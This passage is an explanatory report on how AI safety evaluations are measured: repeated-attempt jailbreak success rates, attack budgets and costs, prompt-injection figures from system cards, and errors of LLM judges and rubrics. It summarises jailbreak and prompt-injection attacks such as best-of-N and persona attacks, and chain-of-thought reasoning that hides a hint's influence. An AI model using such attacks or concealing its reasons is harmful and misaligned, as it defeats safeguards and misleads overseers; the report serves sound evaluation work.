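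The any-of-49 rate, by contrast, rose as the settings became more random. Chouldechova and colleagues explain this by looking at each request separately. Added randomness made many of the easier requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave a small chance of success to some requests that had almost none.

Suppose that under a cautious setting, 20 of 100 requests always succeed and 80 never do, so the one-shot rate and the any-of-49 rate are both 20%. Under a more random setting, the 20 requests succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The one-shot rate is still 20%, but the any-of-49 rate rises to about 94%. An evaluator using the one-shot rate would conclude that the setting has no effect, while one using the any-of-49 rate would call it a serious weakness.

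### Asking again without a jailbreak

If extra attempts can raise a success rate this much, a jailbreak given 50 attempts should at least have to beat 50 attempts at the plain request. Many studies instead compare it with a single plain attempt. For example, Chu and colleagues, whose 160 "harmful" prompts Chouldechova and colleagues had criticised, gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 attempts but scored plain requests once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 0.31 for plain requests and 0.88 for the strongest jailbreak.

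Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain prompts to that model 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, and found an any-of-50 rate of 0.83. This cut the strongest jailbreak's lead over plain prompts from 57 points to 5. Most of the other jailbreaks scored below 0.6. Many of them had appeared to beat plain prompts but did worse than plain prompts sent 50 times.

They caution that the 0.83 and the 0.88 come from different judges, although they expect the judges to agree on most responses. The 5-point gap is too small to interpret without a common judge. Some of the 160 prompts were also harmless, which makes it easier for plain requests to succeed.

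Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, compared 19 attacks with plain requests on six models, using 100 harmful goals. They allowed plain requests as many queries as each group of attacks. Averaged over the models, plain requests succeeded on 22.67% of goals within five queries and 36.83% within 80.

Some attacks did worse than this baseline of plain requests. On the model Vicuna, plain requests succeeded on 98% of goals within 80 queries, while the four attacks with the same budget succeeded on between 70% and 91%. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, three attacks that ask the model to adopt a persona never exceeded 1%, while plain requests reached 7% and 5% with the same budget of five queries. Other attacks still did much better than the baseline. The strongest averaged 92.5% within 36 queries, compared with 34.33% for plain requests.

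Nguyen and colleagues also sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. In their main test, with one response per request, the success rate had been zero under all three scorers. With 100 responses per request, the any-of-100 rate was 50% under the StrongREJECT judge, 80% under the classifier and 100% under keyword matching.

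A one-shot test of 50 requests could easily have missed this. If all the requests were equally vulnerable, a success chance of only 0.7% per response would produce an any-of-100 rate of 50%. Zero successes in 50 responses is compatible with a success chance as high as about 6%.

Nguyen and colleagues also found incoherent text among the responses the scorers counted as successes. When they read the responses themselves, they estimated that about 42% of the requests had at least one real success. They describe this check as informal and subjective, but their estimate is close to the judge's 50%. This suggests that many of the extra successes were real, and that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing.

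Estimated success rates for repeated plain requests to Llama 2 range from 9% in 80 tries, in Luo and Han's study, to 83% in 50 tries, with a third study finding 50% in 100 tries. The three studies used different requests, judges and temperatures, so it is unclear which difference matters most. An evaluator therefore has to measure the baseline in the same set-up as the attack rather than take it from another paper.

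### Changing the budget of two attacks

Nguyen and colleagues also changed the number of responses that two attacks on Vicuna were allowed per request. Under the original settings, an attack called rewriting ran five searches of up to five rounds each, for up to 25 responses, while DeepInception got one. Rewriting succeeded on 64% of the 50 requests and DeepInception on 32%, according to the StrongREJECT judge.

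They then allowed DeepInception five responses and limited rewriting to one search of up to five rounds, so that each attack had at most five responses per request. DeepInception's success rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%, so rewriting went from leading by 32 points to trailing by 50.

The experiment does not show how much of this reversal came from the number of attempts. Rewriting went from five starting points to one, and it also lost most of its responses. Because each revision in a search builds on the ones before it, a single search explores fewer kinds of prompt than five do, however many responses it gets. If five independent searches each had a 16% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 58% of the time. This is close to the original 64%, so the number of searches could account for nearly all of rewriting's fall. Separating the effect of fewer searches from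 the effect of fewer responses would require a run with one search of 25 rounds.

Rewriting also uses more compute under the same response limit, because it makes additional model calls to revise its prompts and check for refusals. Nguyen and colleagues ran each version once, so they do not claim that a repeat would show the same gap. With 50 requests, a reversal this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its exact size is unreliable.

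### Variation within one attack

A named attack is often a family of attacks with different settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) distinguishes three success rates for such a family. The best rate is that of the most successful configuration, the mean rate is the average over all configurations, and the union rate is the share of requests on which at least one configuration works.

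They tested two attacks on the same 100 requests, using nine configurations of PAIR and 36 of bijection learning. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B.

| Attack | Configurations | Best | Mean | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9 | 69% | 39.7% | 88% |
| Bijection learning | 36 | 81% | 15.9% | 100% |

Bijection learning has a higher best success rate than PAIR but a far lower mean. The best rate is relevant to an attacker who already knows which configuration works, perhaps from reading the paper, while the mean is relevant to one who picks a configuration blindly. The mean also depends heavily on which configurations the researchers included. The attack never worked in 15 of the 36 bijection configurations, but the six with the most effective value of one parameter averaged about 66%, and a competent attacker would soon find that value.

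Maple and colleagues recommend that defenders use the union rate, because it includes requests that the best configuration misses. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best bijection configuration succeeded on 17% of requests, but at least one of the 36 configurations succeeded on 43%. The union rate is also an any-of-K rate, with each configuration counting as an attempt. In the table, bijection learning got 36 attempts and PAIR got nine, so their union rates are not directly comparable.

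Some of the union's advantage may also come from luck. With one round of PAIR on Mistral-7B, three prompt templates succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests, and their union covered 48%. Three independent attempts with those success rates would cover 49%. Maple and colleagues attribute the gain to templates that work on different requests. But running one template three times might have done about as well, and they cannot rule this out because their design deliberately avoids repeated sampling.

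### Cost per success

Counting attempts gives a cheap query the same weight as an expensive one. In *When Success Rates Mislead*, Irregular, which tests AI models' hacking abilities, proposes measuring monetary cost instead. It defines the expected cost per success as the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. If each run costs *c* on average and succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* runs on average to succeed once, so the expected cost is *c*/*p*.

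Irregular gives results for an advanced model on two hacking challenges.

| Challenge | Success rate | Cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Moving through a network and exploiting a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

The model has a higher success rate on the second challenge, but the first is the more practical attack because it costs less than a quarter as much. Many criminals could afford $224, even though a success rate of 1.7% might look reassuring in a safety report.

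The expected cost is an average, and many attackers would pay more. With a 1.7% chance of success per run, about 36% of attackers would still not have succeeded after spending $224. An attacker who wanted a 95% chance of success would need about 175 runs, costing roughly $670.

These estimates are also imprecise when successes are rare. Irregular does not give the number of runs, but a success rate of 4.16% is about one in 24. If there was one success in 24 runs, a 95% interval for the success rate would put the expected cost between about $190 and $38,000.

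Irregular argues that cost matters most when attackers can choose among many targets and failure has few consequences. It matters less for a state-backed group attacking a closely watched system, where one failed attempt could alert the defenders, so the group needs a high chance of success in its first few attempts. Because prices change, Irregular suggests reporting the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) as well as the cost in dollars. If a model never succeeds, evaluators should report how much they spent before giving up, because a failure after $10,000 of attempts means much more than one after $2.

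### What developers report

Developers' system cards now often give prompt-injection results for several different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The table shows the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within each number of attempts.

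| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The three models rank in the same order in every column, but the gap between the first and last grows from 0.5 to 5.5 points.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a similar set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks and also charts results for 1, 10 and 15 attempts. At 15 attempts, the attack success rate was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its models without their protections specific to prompt injection.

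The benchmark also changes. The 15-attempt rate for Opus 5 was 2.0% at launch, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but 4.8% in the Fable 5.1 card. Gray Swan had added new attacks and scenarios in the meantime. Anyone comparing the two cards could wrongly conclude that Opus 5 had become less safe.

Some pairs of Claude models do swap ranks in a harder test from the Fable 5.1 card. An automated attacker trained on 40 coding scenarios, then made 200 attempts in each. The results below are for models in reasoning mode, with a safeguard that checks incoming material for injected instructions.

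| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |

Anthropic describes Fable 5.1's attack success rate as the lowest of any model with safeguards on. This is true per attempt, but Sonnet 5 did better when results are counted by scenario. Opus 5 and Fable 5 also swap ranks between the two measures. Each swap depends on a single scenario, so the scenario counts are weak evidence that one model is safer than the other. They are also a poor measure of how far apart the models are, because 200 attempts were enough to break nearly every scenario. Fable 5's per-attempt rate was almost twice that of Opus 5, but attacks on both models succeeded in nearly all 40 scenarios.

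In a test where the models operated a computer, attacks succeeded in two of 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1 and five against Opus 5. Fable 5.1's two failures came in different scenarios, while all five of Opus 5's came in the same one. Fable 5.1 therefore did better by attempts but worse by scenarios, the same reversal as with systems A and B on a much smaller scale. Anthropic rightly treats the difference in attempts as noise, and the difference of one scenario should be treated the same way. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026), published three weeks later, describes the new model as similar to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports.

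A headline rate can also be an average over individual attempts, even when the attacker had many. In an earlier post on browser agents, Anthropic reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 with its newest safeguards. The attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the average alone doesn't show how many environments had at least one successful attack. That share would be about 76% if every attack had an independent 1.4% chance of success, but it could be close to 1.4% if a few environments accounted for all the successes.

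OpenAI uses a per-query average for its internal test of prompt injection, where the share of attacks that models resisted rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, an attacker who made 100 of them would succeed at least once about 98% of the time against Sol and 19% of the time against Astra. The improvement looks much larger over 100 attempts, but so does Astra's remaining vulnerability, at 19% rather than 0.21% per attempt.

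### Plotting success against budget

Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of goals that an attacker achieves against the number of attempts. This success-versus-budget curve shows the one-shot rate and the any-of-*K* rate for every *K* up to the largest budget. For systems A and B, it would show B ahead from the sixth attempt onward, and readers could look up the result for the number of attempts that concerns them. For jailbreaks that unfold over a conversation, OpenAI already publishes a curve of the chance that a model resists all *n* attacks, which is 1 minus the any-of-*n* rate.

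For attacks that simply repeat a prompt, the curve needs no extra responses beyond those for the largest budget. Suppose an evaluator has *N* responses to a request, and *c* of them are harmful. The chance that a random selection of *K* contains at least one harmful response is

1 − C(*N* − *c*, *K*) / C(*N*, *K*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 2 harmful responses out of 100, the estimate for ten attempts is 19.1%. Averaging these estimates over all the requests gives one point on the curve. The method does not work for attacks that adapt, because their later attempts depend on the earlier ones.

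Evaluators cannot safely extrapolate the curve of attack success rate beyond the largest number of attempts they tested. If each attempt at a request has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is only about 10% in 100 attempts, but 95% in 3,000. A curve that looks flat at 100 attempts may therefore rise again with more attempts.

Scorer errors also accumulate as the number of attempts grows. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, but the scorer wrongly labels 1% of its responses harmful. If those errors are independent, the measured chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 63%. A real scorer probably repeats its mistakes on similar responses, which would reduce the inflation. Even so, a scorer that is accurate enough for a single attempt may be useless at 100, so evaluators should have people check the responses that changed a result from failure to success.

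An any-of-K rate also assumes that the attacker can recognise a success. Someone who emails a hidden instruction to steal a file can see whether the file arrives, but a novice who asks for a dangerous recipe 100 times may not know which answer would work. Real attackers may also lose access before they use all K attempts, and Anthropic notes that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

If two models' attack success curves cross, neither model is safer at every attempt budget, so anyone choosing between them must decide which budget matters. Irregular suggests basing the budget on the resources of the attackers in question. An evaluator can do that before running the test, which leaves less room to pick a budget that favours a particular model.

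## LLM judges and the wording of their rubrics

LLM judges now score most large safety tests because they can read a response in context and distinguish real help from empty agreement. But judges make mistakes, and their verdicts can depend on small details of their instructions. Either problem can reverse a conclusion, even if the judge usually agrees with people.

### What a judge receives and returns

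A judge receives the request, the tested model's response and a set of instructions. The instructions contain the rubric and specify the form of the judge's answer, such as yes or no, a score from 1 to 5, or a label with a short reason. A program then extracts the verdict and adds it to the count.

*Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) divides the judge's work into two steps. The judge first has to understand the text, including the kind and severity of harm it involves, and then apply the evaluator's policy. A judge that doesn't know a slang word for alcohol fails at the first step, while one that knows the word but ignores a rule about alcohol fails at the second.

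Extra information can help LLM judges understand what they are scoring. Alloula and colleagues gave 13 judges explanations of slang and events that were probably too recent to be in the judges' training data. The judges' average F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, rose by 0.06.

### How a judge's errors reverse a comparison

The formula that explained the failures of keyword matching also applies to judges. If a share α of a system's responses is truly harmful, a judge's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR) give an expected reported rate of

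TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

The table applies this to two systems on which the judge has the same TPR but different FPRs.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 20% | 10% |
| Judge's TPR | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 5% | 20% |
| Harmful and flagged | 18% | 9% |
| Harmless but flagged | 4% | 18% |
| Reported rate | 22% | 27% |

System B gives half as many harmful responses as A but looks worse, because the judge raises far more false alarms on it.

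Judges make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak study in which a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge both often mislabelled one safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful, a mistake they rarely made with other models. Error rates can also differ between attacks. Some attacks add nonsense characters to a request, which may make the model ramble, and judges sometimes label the rambling harmful.

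A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still produce a false difference between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each system's responses are harmful and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, but it reports a harm rate of 46% for one system and 60% for the other. These figures imply that the judge flags 76% of harmful responses (the TPR) and 16% of harmless ones (the FPR) on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. Missed harm lowers the reported rate and false alarms raise it, but an accuracy score counts both as mistakes. Evaluators therefore need both error rates for each system.

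False alarms distort the result most when harm is rare. Suppose a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and 1% of a model's responses are harmful. The judge will flag about 5.9% of responses, and roughly 85% of those will be harmless. If retraining cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.1%, the flagged share will fall only to about 5.1%.

### Correcting the reported rate

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

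α = (reported − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For system A this gives (22 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 20%, and for system B it gives (27 − 20) / (90 − 20), or 10%, which restores the correct order. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this correction to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. The correction only makes sense if the TPR is higher than the FPR, meaning the judge does better than guessing.

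The correction can't restore the right order if the evaluator uses the same error rates for both systems. With the average FPR of 12.5%, A's corrected rate would be 12.3% and B's 18.7%, so B would still look worse, and by a wider margin than before. Subtracting the same number from two rates and dividing both by the same positive number cannot change which is larger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this problem in real data. Two language models answered exam questions, and LLM judges marked the answers right or wrong. On biology questions, one judge's true positive rate exceeded its false positive rate by 0.38 for one model's answers but by only 0.09 for the other's, which is close to guessing. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In Fiedler's simulations, a shared correction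 could be less accurate than no correction.

A judge's error rates can also differ from one set of responses to another. The MLCommons judge had an FPR of 37.9% when measured against human labels, but it flagged only 11.08% of the benchmark's responses to plain requests. Its FPR on those responses must be lower, because correcting with 37.9% would give a negative rate of harm. The human-labelled responses were presumably harder to judge.

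Estimating error rates for each system takes many human labels. Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error that includes uncertainty about the judge. Suppose A and B are each tested on a very large number of responses, and people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses from each system. The corrected difference is then 10 points with a 95% margin of about 11, so 400 labels are not quite enough to show that B is safer. Most of the uncertainty comes from B's FPR. If people instead label 150 harmless and 50 harmful responses from each system, the margin falls to about 9 points. Lee and colleagues suggest a small pilot to find a good split between harmless and harmful responses.

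Another method, PPI++, starts with the rate people found in a labelled sample of the system's responses, then adjusts it using the judge's verdicts on the rest. Fiedler found that it worked better with poor judges. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can be biased if the labelled sample has a different mix of responses from the test, whereas the 1978 correction works as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Labelling a random sample of the test responses from each system largely avoids both the difference in mix and the change in error rates.

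A reported rate near zero can also mislead if the judge misses most failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of AI agents that handle transactions and found that it caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that people had identified. If a judge that catches 20% of failures flags none of 100 conversations, its long-run flag rate could still be about 3%, which would mean a true failure rate of about 15%. *Catching One in Five* also argues that a rate of zero sets no limit on the true rate without human labels, which is right if nobody knows what share of failures the judge catches in those conversations.

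### Twelve wordings of one rubric

A judge's error rates also depend on how the evaluator words the instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested this by changing only the wording. Six models each gave one response to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response under 12 versions of the instructions.

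Zhang wrote 12 versions, with three wordings for each of the four combinations of two choices. The judge either assessed the response claim by claim or gave one overall verdict, and the wording either gave the judge the persona of a safety expert or was neutral. All 12 versions defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour.

The table shows the percentage of responses that the judge called harmful under the three neutral instructions that asked for an overall verdict.

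| Opening instruction | DeepSeek V3 | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-4.1 | MiniMax M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric." | 31.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 0.5 |
| "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation." | 20.3 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric." | 37.5 | 23.0 | 21.8 | 17.5 | 5.2 | 0.5 |

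DeepSeek's rate differed by 17.2 points between the second and third instructions, which few readers would expect to give different results. Across all 12 versions, its rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 points. The average swing for the six models was 13.4 points. Most of this came from rewording, because the average swing was still 10.8 points when Zhang compared only instructions with the same structure and framing.

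The models' ranking changed much less than their rates. Zhang measured the ranking's stability with Kendall's tau, which is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average tau between two wordings was 0.89. Six models make 15 pairs, so on average two wordings disagreed about the order of fewer than one pair.

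Only two pairs changed order in the published rates. GLM-5 had a higher rate than Sonnet under nine wordings, Sonnet had a higher rate under two, and they tied under one. Sonnet had a higher rate than Kimi under every wording but one. The largest gap among the exceptions was 1.8 points. Zhang also resampled the 400 requests and found that the order of GLM-5 and Sonnet changed between at least two of the 12 wordings in 83.6% of resamples. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because 12 wordings give two similar models many chances to swap order.

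DeepSeek had the highest rate under all 12 wordings, and MiniMax had the lowest or tied for it. MiniMax's rank was less certain, because its order relative to GPT-4.1 changed between wordings in about half the resamples. But nothing in the experiment suggests that rewording the rubric could make DeepSeek look like the safest of the six models.

A rubric's wording can matter more for a pass mark or a comparison across papers than for ranking models under the same rubric. DeepSeek had a higher harmful rate than Sonnet under all twelve wordings. But if a company required a rate below 25%, DeepSeek would pass under six wordings and fail under the other six. If one paper tested DeepSeek with the most lenient wording and another tested Sonnet with the strictest, DeepSeek would look safer, with a harmful rate of 13.3% compared with Sonnet's 21.9%.

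Copyright requests seem to account for most of the swing. They make up 100 of the 400 requests, and the judge's harmful rate on them moved by 39.6 points, enough to move the overall rate by about 10. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, and together the others could move the overall rate by less than 3. The definition of harm may fit copyright badly, since reproducing a protected text doesn't give anyone "actionable information" in the usual sense. The experiment is therefore much weaker evidence that wording changes verdicts about weapons or cybercrime than that it changes verdicts about copyright.

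Zhang had no human labels, so the disagreement does not show which wording is right. The strictest version could be the most accurate, or it could produce the most false alarms.

### Changing the definition of safety

Alloula and colleagues found that changing the definition of safety given to a judge often doesn't change its verdicts, even though harmless rewording can change them a lot. They gave judges a standard safety policy and two altered ones. Under the first altered policy, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under the second, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a question about where to find help.

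On a set of 779 prompts in four languages, more than 15% of verdicts should have changed under the altered policies, but only about 5% did. Judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the standard one. They seem to have relied largely on ideas of safety learned in training, and those ideas happened to match the standard policy.

Alloula and colleagues tested whether the judges were unable to follow instructions by telling them that only ball sports were unsafe. Most judges applied this rule correctly. But the Claude models and a small model called Tiny Aya misjudged between 15% and 45% of the prompts that contained real harm but were safe under the rule.

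Removing the word "safety" also helped. When the judges sorted prompts into classes 1 and 2 using the same altered definitions, they changed more than twice as many verdicts as before, though still too few. Alloula and colleagues also cite an earlier study of four judges, some of which adapted to a simple change from a strict to a lenient definition. Judges can follow a new policy in some cases, but evaluators need to test this on examples where the policy departs from ordinary ideas of safety, because a judge that ignores the policy could still show high agreement on ordinary examples.

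This matters most to evaluators with unusual rules. For example, a newspaper might allow its writing assistant to describe violence in detail. If the judge applies its own stricter standard, an assistant that follows the newspaper's policy could score worse than one that refuses legitimate work.

### Judges under new attacks and models

Developers usually validate a judge against human labels, but attacks can produce kinds of response not in the validation set. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open-weight models under five attack methods, one of which was to repeat the plain request. They then tested four existing judges on a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, where guessing would be right half the time.

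On average, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. The HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's. Moving the threshold for calling a response harmful would not have fixed this. On Llama's responses, a judge called JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

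These results make the judges look worse than they would on a full set of responses. To save money, Schwinn and colleagues had people label only responses that a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and left only harmless responses that the StrongREJECT judge had wrongly flagged. The study therefore shows that the four judges are poor at catching another judge's false alarms, which is much harder than scoring ordinary responses.

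People considered only 22% of the flagged responses harmful. This can be true despite the close match between StrongREJECT and human ratings in Souly and colleagues' tests if harm was rare among the responses. If only 1% of responses were harmful, and a judge flagged 90% of the harmful ones and 3% of the harmless ones, about 77% of the responses it flagged would be harmless. The best-of-N attack makes harmful responses rare because it sends up to 10,000 altered versions of a request, and most of them fail.

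Correcting for false alarms changed which attack looked strongest. In one comparison of five attacks, best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people confirmed as harmful. The correction is rough because it ignores any harm that the first judge missed. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first, because a single flag from best-of-N is weak evidence that the attack worked.

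*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability in Garak, a tool that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports their success rates. Most of Garak's built-in scorers are text rules. Erez and colleagues compared the scorers with a Grok 4.1 judge on about 23,000 responses from three models. The scorers and the judge disagreed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of 25 attack categories, on more than half of responses in six categories, and on 97% in one.

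Disagreement on individual responses doesn't always change the success rate, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out. But when two scorers disagree on 97% of responses, at least one must be badly wrong about what counts as a success. In that category, Garak's scorer agreed with a separate GPT-5.2 judge on 2% of responses, while Grok agreed with that judge on 93.7%.

Across the 22 unstable categories, Grok agreed with GPT-5.2 on 89% of responses, while Garak's scorers agreed with it on 72%. Garak's scorers did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing all of them would make some results worse. Erez and colleagues call these figures accuracy, but part of Grok's advantage could come from Grok and GPT-5.2 making the same mistakes, since both are language models.

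### Mentioning a hint or depending on it

Two scorers can also disagree because they measure different things under the same name. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) studied whether models are honest in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before an answer. Safety researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading this reasoning, which works only if it reveals what influenced the model.

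Young used 10,276 cases in which a model changed its answer to match a misleading hint, such as a professor's suggestion. A chain of thought counted as faithful if it acknowledged the hint as a factor in the answer. One scorer searched for phrases that mention the hint and passed any case it missed to a panel of three language models. The other, a Claude Sonnet 4 judge, assessed whether the model had treated the hint as a reason for its answer.

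The overall faithfulness rate was 82.6% with the first scorer and 69.7% with the second. The table shows how four of the 12 models ranked.

| Model | Phrases and panel | Rank | Sonnet judge | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 1 | 68.3% | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 2 | 89.9% | 1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 9 | 81.0% | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 12 | 39.7% | 12 |

Two scorers evaluated the same reasoning from 12 models, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.67. Switching from the first scorer to the second moved Qwen from first to seventh and OLMo from ninth to third. The first scorer ranked Qwen as the most honest model and the second ranked DeepSeek highest, but both put Seed last by a wide margin.

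The scorers disagreed most about hints that appeal to a model's tendency to please, such as an answer suggested by a professor. The first scorer called the reasoning faithful in 97.3% of these cases, and the Sonnet judge did so in 53.9%. In 883 cases only the first scorer called the reasoning faithful, and in two cases only Sonnet did. In a typical disputed response, the model mentions the professor's suggestion, works through the problem and says it reached the same answer. The first scorer accepts the mention as enough for the reasoning to be faithful. Sonnet does not, because the model presents its answer as the result of independent work, and so Sonnet treats the suggestion as incidental.

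Young considers both readings defensible. For someone who monitors reasoning for warning signs, a mention may be enough, because it reveals the hint. Sonnet's stricter standard is better for testing whether a model is honest about its reasons. Every model in the data had switched to the hinted answer, so a claim to have reached it independently is suspicious. Young had no human labels, and either scorer could also make plain mistakes. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion paper by Young, reports that faithfulness ranges from 39.7% to 89.9% across the models, as scored by the Sonnet judge. The other scorer would have given a range of 37.1% to 98.9%.

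### Yes-or-no and graded rubrics

A yes-or-no rubric requires the judge to decide where partial help becomes harmful. Two judges that draw that line in different places can rank models differently, even if they interpret every response the same way. Suppose model A gives partial help with 30 of 100 harmful requests and full help with 5, while model B gives partial help with 5 and full help with 15. A judge that counts only full help reports 5% for A and 15% for B. A judge that also counts partial help reports 35% for A and 20% for B.

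A graded rubric would record both kinds of help, so readers could see that the ranking depends on the threshold for counting a response as harmful. Evaluators could also change the threshold later without judging the responses again. Schwinn and colleagues used a five-level scale for their human labels and counted level 3 and above as harmful. Level 3 covers responses with some relevant information but major caveats or gaps, so another team could reasonably have set the threshold at level 4.

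Graded scores are useful only if the judge can distinguish the levels. Schwinn and colleagues found no consistent relationship between individual judges' scores and human ratings across the scale. The StrongREJECT judge in Nguyen and colleagues' study seems to have given nearly every response a score close to 0 or 1, despite its graded rubric. None of these studies compared a yes-or-no rubric with a graded one using the same judge and the same human labels, so it is unclear which rubric is more accurate.

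Evaluators can also ask several narrow yes-or-no questions. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, six judges assessed whether each response refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained itself, gave warnings and took account of the user's culture. Separate questions distinguish a refusal from a safe answer, which a single verdict can confuse. But they don't make a vague question clearer, and the judges still disagreed sharply about some criteria.

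### Single judges and panels

A panel of judges should be more reliable than one judge if its members make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time.

LLM judges share many of their mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues tested each of their four judges on the responses that the other three had all misjudged. Three of the judges were 51% to 59% accurate overall but only 17% to 30% accurate on these responses. On some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong, so agreement within a panel is not good evidence that the panel is right.

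A panel can also do worse than its best member. In Erez and colleagues' study, a majority vote of Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Phi-4 agreed with the GPT-5.2 judge on 88.1% of responses, compared with 89.3% for Grok alone. Panels may be more useful for finding disputed responses for people to read than for settling the disputes.

### Where judges agree

Judges agree much more closely when a criterion refers to something visible in the text. Vishnubhotla and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance like Cohen's kappa but works with any number of scorers. On responses to requests about violence and other obvious harms, alpha was between 0.89 and 0.93 in all six languages they tested when the question was whether the model had refused. It ranged from 0.42 in Telugu to 0.61 in French when the question was whether the response was safe.

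Alpha for safety was about zero in every language for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and for automated decisions about people. In English, the judges gave the same verdict 73.8% of the time, but most of them called nearly every response safe, so this agreement was no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The judges seem to have had different policies on financial advice, and the rubric didn't specify which to apply.

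Careful instructions can also bring a judge's verdicts close to a human's. Erez and colleagues instructed their GPT-5.2 judge to work through several checks before each verdict. On 200 responses, it agreed with a human annotator 93% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. The annotator was the paper's first author, so an independent reader might have agreed less often. Seven of the judge's 14 errors were false alarms in two categories, where it scored partial successes as complete ones. An evaluator could probably prevent many of these by stating in the rubric exactly what a response must contain to count as a success.

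## Excluded answers, abstentions and answer format

A safety score depends on which responses it covers and how a scorer labels them. Evaluators may drop answers that a program can't read, ignore questions that a model declined to answer, or score a model only on the cases it got right. Any of these choices can reverse a comparison, even if every label is correct. Changing the format of the questions can also reverse a comparison.

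### Unreadable answers

Gringras's study of scaffolds scored multiple-choice answers with a program that looked for the last valid answer marker in each response, such as "Answer: (A)". If the program found no valid letter, Gringras counted the response as unsafe in the main analysis, but also calculated the results without these responses.

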